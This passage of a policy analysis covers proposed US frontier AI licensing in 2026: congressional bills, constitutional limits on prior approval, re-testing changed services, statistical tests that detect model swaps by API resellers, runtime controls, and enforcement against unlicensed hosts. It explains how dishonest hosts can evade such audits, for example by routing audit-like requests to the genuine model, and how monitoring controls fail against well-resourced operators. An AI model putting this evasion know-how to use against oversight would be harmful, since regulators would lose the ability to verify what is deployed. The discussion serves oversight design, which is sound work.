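Both accounts can be accurate, because Section 3(c) limits only what the order itself authorises, not the export laws, which already let the Commerce Department demand licences. Anthropic therefore faced a literal licence requirement, while OpenAI faced a request from a government that had just shown it could impose one. Two companies are a small sample, and outsiders don't know what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The best evidence for the administration would be a company that refused such a request, released its model anyway and suffered no consequences.

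The system gives companies very little protection. The criteria are secret, the total waiting time has no limit, and the order requires no written reasons and creates no right to appeal. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could give one political party early access to a new model and not the other, or delay a company while clearing a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but the public would have a hard time detecting either under an unpublished framework. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

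### What Congress has proposed

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the oldest of the main bills in September 2025. The bill, whose text is in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have the Energy Department test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that released such a model without taking part in the testing would pay at least $1 million a day. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights.

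But the bill doesn't set a minimum test result for release. The developer gets a formal report on the risks and can still release a model that did very badly. It may not even have to wait for the report, because it can release the model once it has joined the programme and handed over what the department asked for. The bill therefore requires developers only to follow a process, which is a fairly weak limit on release. Its sponsors meant it partly as research, since the department would have to recommend a permanent system, possibly including licences, within 360 days.

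Senator Mark Warner's bill would have given the government 45 days of access to a model, but opponents blocked it on 29 September 2026. Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune held talks on a broader deal. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes one idea from the Senate discussions: letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The company would bear the burden of proof, but only after an official decided to ask. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

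Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, then published principles that would give the federal government a role in testing, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported on 7 October. ARI (2026) and other advocacy organisations had asked for more in September, when they wrote to Senate leaders to demand binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits.

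#### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed procedure for blocking a model. Licensed private organisations would assess the largest developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer could normally respond and fix the problem before a suspension, unless the danger was too urgent.

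Suppose the secretary suspends a model on day 0 with a provisional order.

1. **By day 10**, the developer can apply for a hearing, at which the secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order and share the information behind it.
2. **By day 40** at the latest, the secretary decides the case.
3. **By day 45**, the provisional order expires unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one, which requires a full written finding.
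4. **After 90 more days**, the final order expires too. The secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The developer can ask the secretary at any point to lift the order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. Breaking an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

The expiry dates are the best part of this design, because the government has to keep making its case. The hearing is weaker than it looks, because the secretary who issued the order, or an officer the secretary picks, decides the outcome. A developer generally can't challenge the order in court until it becomes final. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have ten days to set a timetable. If everyone used all the time allowed, about eight weeks would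 pass before a judge scheduled the case.

The word "imminent" is also less restrictive than a reader might expect. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and the risk only has to be foreseeable and material. A model that can help build a biological weapon arguably poses a present risk even if nobody will attempt an attack for years. A court would have to decide whether the risk or the attack must be near.

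The bill was partly a response to the events of June. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the emergency section as the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Using export controls for that purpose would be unlawful, and the developer could sue. But an official could avoid the clause by giving another reason, such as theft by a foreign government. The clause also protects only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the bill wouldn't stop the Commerce Department from using export controls on models trained with less. According to the account Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave in December, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold. The department could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

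Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that a separate House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). A developer that publishes its weights can't shut down copies on other people's machines, so this duty could rule out publishing the weights of the most powerful models, depending on how officials interpret it.

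#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay the evaluators who test their models, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

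The Commerce Department couldn't issue the order itself. It would have to ask a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

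After the events of June, a company would understandably prefer to have a judge decide, because judges don't award contracts or need to win elections. But the model stays available while the department writes its petition and the court hears the case, and few judges can assess a biology test without help. A law could leave the decision to a judge but deal with the delay by letting the department suspend a model for, say, ten days while it goes to court.

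Hashim also criticises the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves and for giving the department no power to set standards for them. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the part of the draft overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised a revision.

#### The bills on the table in December

In the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a full discussion draft followed within two weeks. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes "strong government oversight and due process", with civil penalties and a targeted emergency power. In the draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models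 would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It is the only one of these bills that requires approval before a model is released.

| Bill | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Latest status |
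|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Energy Department | Nobody, once the developer takes part | In committee since September 2025; the sponsors pressed for a vote in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | July version in committee; revised version from Representative Lori Trahan |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Anthropic promised revisions in October |
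| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, which must approve each release | Introduced 3 December 2026 |

The bills have also moved away from overriding state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on frontier AI audits, transparency and incident reports. Its predecessor, the Great American AI Act, had a similar clause. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that bill harmful on balance because of the clause, even though he considered its safety rules the best yet proposed. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws. If one of them passed, a developer might need to comply with both federal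 and California law.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed expires then. The sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, but Trump could veto whatever passes. He signed an order in June that disclaimed licensing.

### Free speech and prior approval

Any American rule that makes model release conditional on safety evidence will be challenged in court, and the most serious challenge will probably rest on the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before someone may publish.

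The Supreme Court set the basic conditions in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The censor must go to court and bear the burden of proof, it can delay the film only briefly, and the judge must decide quickly. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), a case about obscene photographs seized by customs officers, the Court specified time limits, allowing 14 days to start the court case and 60 to finish it.

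Whether those conditions apply to AI depends on whether releasing a model is speech. The closest precedents are challenges to the export licences that the government required for encryption software in the 1990s. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint on a mathematician who wanted to publish source code. The full court cancelled that ruling by agreeing to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, but it did not rule out government regulation of what code does.

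Model weights are a harder case than source code because nobody reads 100 billion numbers the way programmers read code to learn from it. A government lawyer would compare the weights to a machine part. The developer's lawyer would answer that researchers publish weights to share their work and that the model's answers are made of words. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, so neither side can be confident.

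The rule's purpose matters too. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court excused a permit system for park events from the *Freedman* conditions because officials weren't judging what anyone would say. The officials still needed clear standards that a court could apply. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network looks similar, since it measures what the software does. A rule requiring Tarnside to block answers about pathogens regulates their content, so a judge would probably review it more strictly. It might still survive, since in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even expert advice and training.

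The safety argument for a gate is strongest when a developer is about to publish dangerous weights. The difficulty for legislators is that the constitutional objection is also strongest then, because publishing weights looks more like speech than anything else an AI company does. Tarnside, which sells a service over the internet, would have a weaker free-speech claim.

The First Amendment can apply even when the government calls a system voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had only "advised" distributors that certain books were objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship. It applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), about a financial regulator who allegedly pressed insurers to drop a gun-rights group. OpenAI could have used these cases to argue that the request about GPT-5.6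 carried an implied threat. But it would have had to sue a government whose goodwill it needed, and it got clearance within two weeks.

A company can also claim that the government is punishing it for its opinions. Anthropic did so after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal court in California had found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court upheld a parallel one, made under a different law, by two votes to one. A developer that believes an official refused its licence in retaliation therefore has a real claim, but it may not succeed, particularly if the official can point to national security.

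### Authority, deference and hearings

Even if a release gate doesn't violate the First Amendment, an agency needs authority from Congress to run one. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. Deciding which AI models Americans may use would surely qualify. An agency that based a licensing system on a general power to promote standards would probably lose in court.

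The export controls have a firmer legal basis, because Congress gave the Commerce Department broad power over exports of software and technology. A company could argue that closing a service to Americans isn't export control, but it would have trouble getting ordinary court review. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to consult the public and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. The company could still bring constitutional claims. The exemption makes export law attractive to an administration that wants to act quickly, but the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would partly remove that option.

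Congress also can't delegate its power without guidance, but this limit is loose. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which an agency set the charges under fairly general instructions. A private company helped with the calculations, but the agency made the final decisions. By that reasoning, private organisations could test Tarnside's filter and recommend a result, as long as an official made the decision. A law that let a private auditor grant or refuse the licence would be more vulnerable to legal challenge.

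Hawley and Blumenthal's bill puts unusually tight limits on delegation. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models it covers, but the definition would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. A court would therefore have little to object to, but the 10^26 threshold would stay in place until Congress acted.

When a company challenges a refusal, the statute determines how closely the court reviews it. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have interpreted ambiguous laws themselves, but they usually still accept an agency's judgement on technical facts unless it is arbitrary. The FRONTIER Act keeps this deference on technical facts, so a judge who doubted the secretary's biology test would overturn the refusal only if relying on the test was unreasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would make their own assessment of the test.

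The Constitution also requires a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's property. An applicant for a new licence has a weaker claim to that protection than a company that already has one. But under a shall-issue rule, Tarnside could argue that its passing score entitled it to the licence, while under a may-issue rule it would have been entitled to very little. The choice of rule therefore affects how much of a hearing the government owes an applicant.

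In an emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, if they hold it soon enough. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which a suspended bank officer might wait 90 days for a decision. The FRONTIER Act allows at most 40 days from the order to the secretary's decision, which is less than half as long.

Secret criteria are harder to defend. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court reviewed a presidential order forcing a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a naval training site. It held that the government could keep its classified evidence secret but had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. If the NSA's benchmark became the basis for a compulsory licence, a developer who was refused one could probably demand similar treatment. The developer might get its scores and a summary of what the model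 did, but not the tasks themselves.

### Which designs stand the best chance in court

Anthropic's draft would be the safest from a constitutional challenge, because the government has to convince a judge before it can stop a release, but it would also be among the slowest ways to stop a dangerous model. A shall-issue licence would be the next safest from challenge, if Congress creates it by statute, publishes the pass mark, and bases the test on what a model can do. An official who can only compare a score with a published number has little room to punish a critic, and a court can check the decision quickly.

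The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would probably survive a claim that the procedure was unfair, but they are more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. If a court decided that publishing weights is speech, a suspension of up to 45 days without a judge would be hard to justify, given that customs officers in 1971 had 14 days to go to court. The bill lets developers argue that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but it doesn't clearly let them argue that a particular provisional order violates their rights. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that allows immediate review of any order against publishing weights.

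The MONITOR Act faces the most legal risk because it blocks the release of every covered model until an official approves it. Its chances in court would depend heavily on short deadlines, clear standards and quick court review. The SAFE AI Act is somewhat safer legally if the secretary has to act to block a release, since a developer that hears nothing can release its model. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit how fast companies improve their models is the part most likely to draw a separate lawsuit.

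The arrangement the government used in 2026 has the weakest legal basis, at least where it relies on informal requests. It may also be the hardest to challenge, because a company that receives a phone call instead of an order has no written decision to bring to court, and its model would probably be out of date by the time a judge ruled.

Tarnside would do best under a statute combining several of these provisions. It would automatically get its licence with 950 correct blocks, or receive a written refusal within 30 days. If the regulator later suspended the licence, it would have to defend the decision before a judge within two weeks.

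## Checking the running model after approval and stopping unlicensed ones

An approval applies to the service the regulator tested, but services change constantly. Suppose Tarnside gets its licence in March. By September it has fine-tuned the model for customer service, rewritten the system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation), connected the model to a search engine, relaxed the filter, and switched to a compressed copy of the weights to save money. Tarnside may have had a good reason for each change, but nobody has tested the service its customers now use.

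Hosts do change the models they serve. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024 with answers from Meta's published weights. Eleven services gave measurably different answers, and some differed more than an entirely different model would have.

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change its output on others. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code and then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through 1,000 examples, its continuations had changed enough for a statistical test to detect the difference more than half the time. This makes it harder for Tarnside to argue that tuning for customer service can't have affected what its model says about pathogens, though it doesn't show that the model Gao and colleagues tested became more dangerous.

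### When a change needs a new test

The strictest rule would require re-approval for every change. If each decision took 30 days and Tarnside changed something every week, about four versions would be awaiting approval at any time, and a security fix would wait a month.

Under a notification rule, Tarnside tells the regulator about a change and goes ahead. This is much faster, but an unsafe change stays live until somebody reads the notice. If the 663 models in China's filing system each changed once a week, the regulator would receive about 34,500 notices a year.

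With periodic review, the regulator re-tests the service on fixed dates, regardless of what the operator has reported. A harmful change made at a random time would be in use for an average of six months before an annual review, or about six and a half weeks before a quarterly one. Periodic review is slow, but it can catch changes that Tarnside hid or didn't notice.

A sensible rule would depend on which evidence the change undermines.

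| Change at Tarnside | Effect on the evidence | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold on the same filter | The filter blocks everything it blocked before, and more | Notify |
| Relaxed threshold or retrained filter | The old catch rate no longer holds | Repeat the filter test first |
| Fine-tuned or replaced weights | The capability results and the filter result are both in doubt | Repeat both tests first |
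| Compressed weights | Usually little changes, but not always | Repeat the filter test and a short capability test first |
| New tool, such as web search | The model can do things the old test didn't cover | Run a test for agents first |
| Urgent security fix | Probably none | Go live, then repeat the filter test within three days |

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to treat compression separately. Two models with at least 70 billion parameters scored within a point of their originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics after compression to 8 bits per weight, but a model with 8 billion parameters fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on the harder mathematics test.

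Tarnside could repeat the filter test for each new filter without involving an official. It already ran the secret questions in an enclave when it applied, using a few dollars' worth of computing. The new version could go live as soon as the hardware signed a passing score. The regulator would again need a count of the attempts.

It should also compare each version with the approved one. Suppose Tarnside's filter blocked 960 requests when it got the licence, and each small adjustment lets four more through. After three adjustments it blocks 948 and would fail, although no single change looked important. China's standard requires a new assessment only after an "important" update, which it doesn't define, so it could miss this kind of gradual decline.

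Even a service that never changes needs an expiry date on its licence, because attackers keep improving. Ansari suggests modelling post-approval checks on drug safety monitoring, in which regulators collect reports of harm from medicines already in use. A similar reporting channel for AI, run by the regulator, wouldn't depend on Tarnside reporting itself. Ansari also cites a proposal to copy aviation by separating incident reports from legal liability, which might make Tarnside's engineers more willing to report that they had left the filter off for a weekend.

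### Checking from outside which model is running

A host can save a lot of money by quietly serving a cheaper model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, while the listed price for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b was 15 cents. A reseller that charged for GPT-6 Sol but served gpt-oss-120b would save more than 98% of the cost.

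Some resellers appear to sell one model under another's name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. The researchers found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three in depth. Of the 24 model offerings they checked, 11 failed an identity test. Two of the services sold something labelled GPT-5 whose answers most resembled those of a small Chinese open-weight model.

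The swapped models were safer than the official ones in some tests and more dangerous in others. Under one type of jailbreak, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on a scale of how harmful its answers were, while all three resellers' versions scored about 0.67. Under another, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04, compared with 0.02 for the official model. A regulator that tested only the official models could therefore overestimate or underestimate how harmful these services' answers are.

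#### The principle of the test

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one answer says little about which model produced it. But models have habits. Asked many times to pick a number, one model might choose 7 far more often than another. An auditor can put the same questions repeatedly to the service and to a trusted copy of the claimed model, and then compare how often each answer appears. Cai and colleagues write the two possibilities as

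H₀: P_service(y | x) = P_reference(y | x) for every prompt x

H₁: P_service(y | x) ≠ P_reference(y | x) for some prompt x

where P(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. The auditor starts from H₀, an honest service, and rejects it if the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose a trusted copy of Tarnside's model picks 7 in 700 of 1,000 tries, while Tarnside's service picks it in 25 of 50. The standard measure of the gap is

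χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

where the expected counts assume that both sets of answers came from one model. Here χ² is about 8.9. If the models were the same, a gap that large would appear only about three times in 1,000. That probability is called the p-value.

Miao and colleagues use five questions of this kind, each asked 50 times, and combine the five p-values with

T = (1/5) × Σ tan[π(½ − p)]

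This formula gives great weight to a single very small p-value. If one question has p = 0.0001 and the other four have p = 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0005. The test can therefore detect a swap even when only one of the five questions distinguishes the two models.

Gao and colleagues' earlier method works on ordinary text. It counts how many positions in two answers contain the same token, averages that similarity S over many pairs, and computes

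D = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

If both sets of answers came from the same model, D should be close to zero. To find out how large D could get by chance, the auditor can shuffle the two sets together many times and recompute D each time.

#### How often it works

| Test and study | What it had to detect | Substitutions caught | Honest services flagged |
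|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test, in their simulations | Compressed or watermarked copies, about 10 answers per prompt | 77.4% (median) | 5% by design |
| The same test, in Zhang and colleagues' trial | Three known swaps | 81.3% | 4.7% |
| LLMmap, in Zhang and colleagues' trial | The same three swaps | 95% | 3% |
| Miao and colleagues' test | Swaps among 16 models, 250 requests per audit | Over 99.5% correct decisions for the four models studied most closely | 5% by design |

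LLMmap sends a service specially written questions and compares its answers with a database of known models. Zhang and colleagues tried LLMmap and the older test on services they had set up themselves, so they knew which ones were cheating.

The last row is the most impressive, and each of those audits cost between $0.003 and $0.048. But the 99.5% is an average over 15 dishonest services and one honest service for each claimed model. A test that caught every swap could wrongly flag the honest service 8% of the time and still reach 99.5%. False alarms matter a lot to a regulator that audits often. At the 5% rate the test is designed for, an honest Tarnside would face about 18 false alarms in a year of daily audits. If the regulator acted only when a second audit also failed, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly act against Tarnside about once a year.

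#### Where it fails

Cai and colleagues tried to defeat these methods and mostly succeeded. They trained text classifiers to tell original models from compressed copies, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, though the same technique had scored about 98% on unrelated models. Gao and colleagues' test did much worse here than in their own simulations. On smaller models, it caught less than 20% of compressed copies. On larger ones, when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy, it flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one.

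A host can also recognise the audit. Somebody who asks for a random number 50 times in an afternoon doesn't look like an ordinary customer, so the host can send those requests to the genuine model and everybody else's to a cheaper one. Asking the model its name is even easier to defeat, because a system prompt telling it that it is Llama is often enough.

Harmless differences can also make an approved model look like a different one. Cai and colleagues ran two open-weight models with randomness switched off and sent the same 100 questions to commercial hosts of those models. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in software and in how the chips round numbers. Miao and colleagues found that changing the system prompt or a setting can trigger an alarm even though the model is the same.

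A regulator has advantages that these researchers lacked. It can make Tarnside disclose its system prompt and settings, and it can download the public weights to run its own reference copy. It can also require Tarnside, as a condition of its licence, to supply log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word it produced. Cai and colleagues found these the strongest evidence available from software, but hosts can withhold them from customers. Even under that condition, a dishonest host could supply genuine figures only for requests it took to be an audit.

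None of these tests shows whether the filter is on, because they use the model's answers to harmless questions. For Tarnside the filter matters more, and it should be easier to check because a fixed filter gives nearly the same result each time it is given the same text. The regulator could choose 50 requests that the approved version only just blocks and send them from ordinary customer accounts. If Tarnside had relaxed the threshold, many of them would get through.

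Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test works reliably against a determined cheat, and they regard attested hardware as the strongest solution. Outside tests would still be useful alongside it, because a request from an ordinary account might reach a second, unprotected server that an enclave's reports can't reveal.

### Twenty controls on a running model

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy, *Beyond Training*, covers a much wider range of controls, listing twenty mechanisms that work while a model is running. Six monitor use, for example by counting tokens or identifying customers. Seven verify claims, for example through attestation. The other seven enforce rules and include output filters, rate limits and account suspension.

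Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale of readiness, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen were "currently deployable", two were two or three years away, two needed perhaps five to ten years of research, and one was speculative. "Currently deployable" means only that a major company already runs the underlying technology. For instance, reporting the results of capability tests counts as deployable, although none of the four companies cryptographically signs its results. A regulator would therefore have to trust them.

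Ansari also assessed the twenty mechanisms against people trying to evade them, in four roles (developer, operator, user and fine-tuner) and at three levels of skill and resources. Thirteen mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user backed by a state. Against a state-level operator, three offer partial protection (attestation, signed records of tool use, and rate limits) and seventeen are inadequate, mostly because such an operator can run the model on its own machines, away from the platforms where the controls work.

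Tarnside, a company with a dozen staff and rented chips, is at the other end of the scale. All seven enforcement mechanisms rate as adequate against an operator with so few resources. A licensing regime built on today's commercial tools would therefore work best on small hosts, where a single approved model probably does the least damage.

Ansari rates output filtering as inadequate against a moderately skilled fine-tuner, who can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model. But that rating covers the mechanism as a whole, and a separate filter like Tarnside's can keep working after the model is fine-tuned. If a customer uploaded a fine-tuned version to Tarnside's servers, the filter could still block its answers unless the customer had also trained the model to disguise them.

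These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five. The agreement score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect, but a stricter calculation gives 0.53. Changing one rating would move the first figure by about 0.13. Nobody else checked the ratings for different adversaries, which support the most important conclusions. Ansari also confirmed the companies' features by keyword search instead of reading their documentation in full, and the documentation dates from May 2026. At least one rating already looks too pessimistic. Ansari listed cryptographic proofs of a model's output among the mechanisms that needed five to ten years, but prototypes such as FlashProve appeared in November.

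### Where unlicensed services can be stopped

Suppose a rival of Tarnside downloads the same model and sells unfiltered access to it without ever applying for a licence. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that a rule works better the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. Here that actor may be the rival's cloud provider, its chip maker, or the website that distributes the model.

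#### Cloud hosts

Cloud companies could refuse to serve anyone without a licence, and they already have much of what they would need to do so. All four companies in Ansari's survey identify their customers and control which models each account may use. For certain advanced models, Google also requires customers to accept extra terms before they get access, and it keeps their prompts and the answers for 60 days. Adding a licence check to a system like that would take only modest work.

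It would cover models that the cloud company itself offers. Tarnside's rival instead rents bare chips and loads its own weights, so the cloud company may see little beyond a billing record. Ansari's April survey of hardware controls describes classifiers that recognised AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but the rival isn't training anything. Nobody has systematically tested those classifiers on customers who disguise their work, and a customer can also split the work between several cloud companies.

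Small users are even harder to catch. A model the size of Tarnside's fits on two H100 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, someone could run the model privately for five hours for $30. Any reporting threshold low enough to cover that rental would also cover many students.

#### Chips that need a licence

A chip could be designed to run only with a valid digital licence, or to stop after a permitted number of operations. One design Ansari describes spreads 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, and each checks the licence separately. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another puts a single supervising processor in a tamper-proof case. The cheapest would adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, but those counters are meant for debugging, and software can access them.

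None of the purpose-built designs has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread widely. Even if work began at the end of 2026, the controls wouldn't be widespread until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and most chips sold before then would lack them. Counting operations also can't show their purpose, so it might limit how much the rival sells but wouldn't make the rival use a filter.

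#### App stores and model repositories

App stores and sites such as Hugging Face can remove unlicensed apps and models, and they already remove uploads that break their own rules. US law also provides a precedent for compulsory removal. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Curl and Rozenshtein describe, requires platforms to take down intimate deepfakes after receiving a notice. A similar duty could cover weights that a regulator has listed as dangerous, though it would face a stronger free-speech challenge. Removal discourages casual users by making a model harder to find, but it doesn't delete copies already downloaded.

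#### Fines and revocation

A regulator can fine Tarnside or revoke its licence because Tarnside has an address, a bank account and customers it wants to keep. Many unlicensed hosts may have none of these. Of the 17 resellers in Zhang and colleagues' audit, 15 belonged to individuals whom outsiders couldn't identify, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

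Those resellers depend on accounts with the companies whose models they resell. If OpenAI finds such an account, it can close it. A seller of access to an open-weight model has no such supplier, so a regulator would have to target the seller's cloud provider, web address or payments.

| Point of control | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosts | Customer identification, access control by account, some procedures for suspension | A legal duty to check for an AI licence; knowledge of what runs on rented chips |
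| Chips | Performance counters | A working prototype of a purpose-built chip that needs a licence |
| App stores and repositories | Removal under the sites' own rules | A duty to remove unlicensed models; control over existing copies |
| Fines and revocation | Fines under European and state AI laws | In most countries, a licence to revoke; an address for anonymous hosts |

### When anyone can run the model

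The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and a month later the model led all open-weight models on an independent index of capability, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

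The precaution had a small effect, taking away about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have passed a process gate that required only the removal of dangerous material, but it would have failed an outcome gate with a limit of, say, 50% on the hacking test, with or without the removal. Further training may also restore what the removal took out, as the UK AI Security Institute found with some protein models, and anyone with the weights can now try this.

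In the 12 days between the launch and the publication of the weights, Moonshot ran the only copies and could have added a filter, suspended suspicious customers or withdrawn the model. A law could therefore require one licence to offer a model as a service and a stricter one to publish its weights. Twelve days is too short for a thorough test, so the second licence would need a longer minimum wait.

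After 4 November, a gate could still cover commercial hosts, which would help because the largest open models need more hardware than most people own. Gao and colleagues observed that most users of Llama 3.1 405B had to rely on somebody else's service. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse such a model, of whom 900 would use a commercial host and 100 can run it themselves. If every host has a filter and the filters stop 85% of the 900, that is 765 people. If a third of those then rent chips and run the model privately, the gate has stopped 510 of the 1,000. The other 490 probably include the most skilled and best-funded, so the harm would fall by less than half.

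Ansari says that platform controls cannot monitor a model running on somebody's own computer with no connection to a commercial platform, and that hardware controls are the only fallback. Chips that require a licence are at least five years from wide use, so a regulator has no general technical way to stop private use today. The police can still investigate someone who attempts an attack, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can still screen their orders.

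Requiring safety tests before closed models are released can also give defenders some warning. If a closed model failed a test because it could hack software, companies could use the four to seven months before open models catch up to fix the flaws it had found. The warning helps less against pathogens, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than fixing a program.

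Only a requirement that applies before publication covers every copy, and enforcing it takes authority over the developer. An American regulator could have required American hosts to filter Kimi K3.1 Pro or American repositories to remove it, but it couldn't have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights in China. The Chinese government could have, but the tests in its filing system don't measure hacking skill. Adding a hacking test to that system, and applying it before developers publish weights, would probably do more to control the next such model than any rule for American hosts.

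## How the rules change the behaviour of developers, operators and auditors

Even a regulator with full authority over a company doesn't control how the company responds. Tarnside could improve its filter, look for the cheapest one that qualifies, cheat, or stop serving the country that made the rule. Its choice will depend largely on how much each option costs.

### When obeying costs less than cheating

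The economist Gary Becker set out the simplest model of this decision in 1968. A company complies if

C < p × F

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the regulator catches a violation, and F is what the company loses if that happens.

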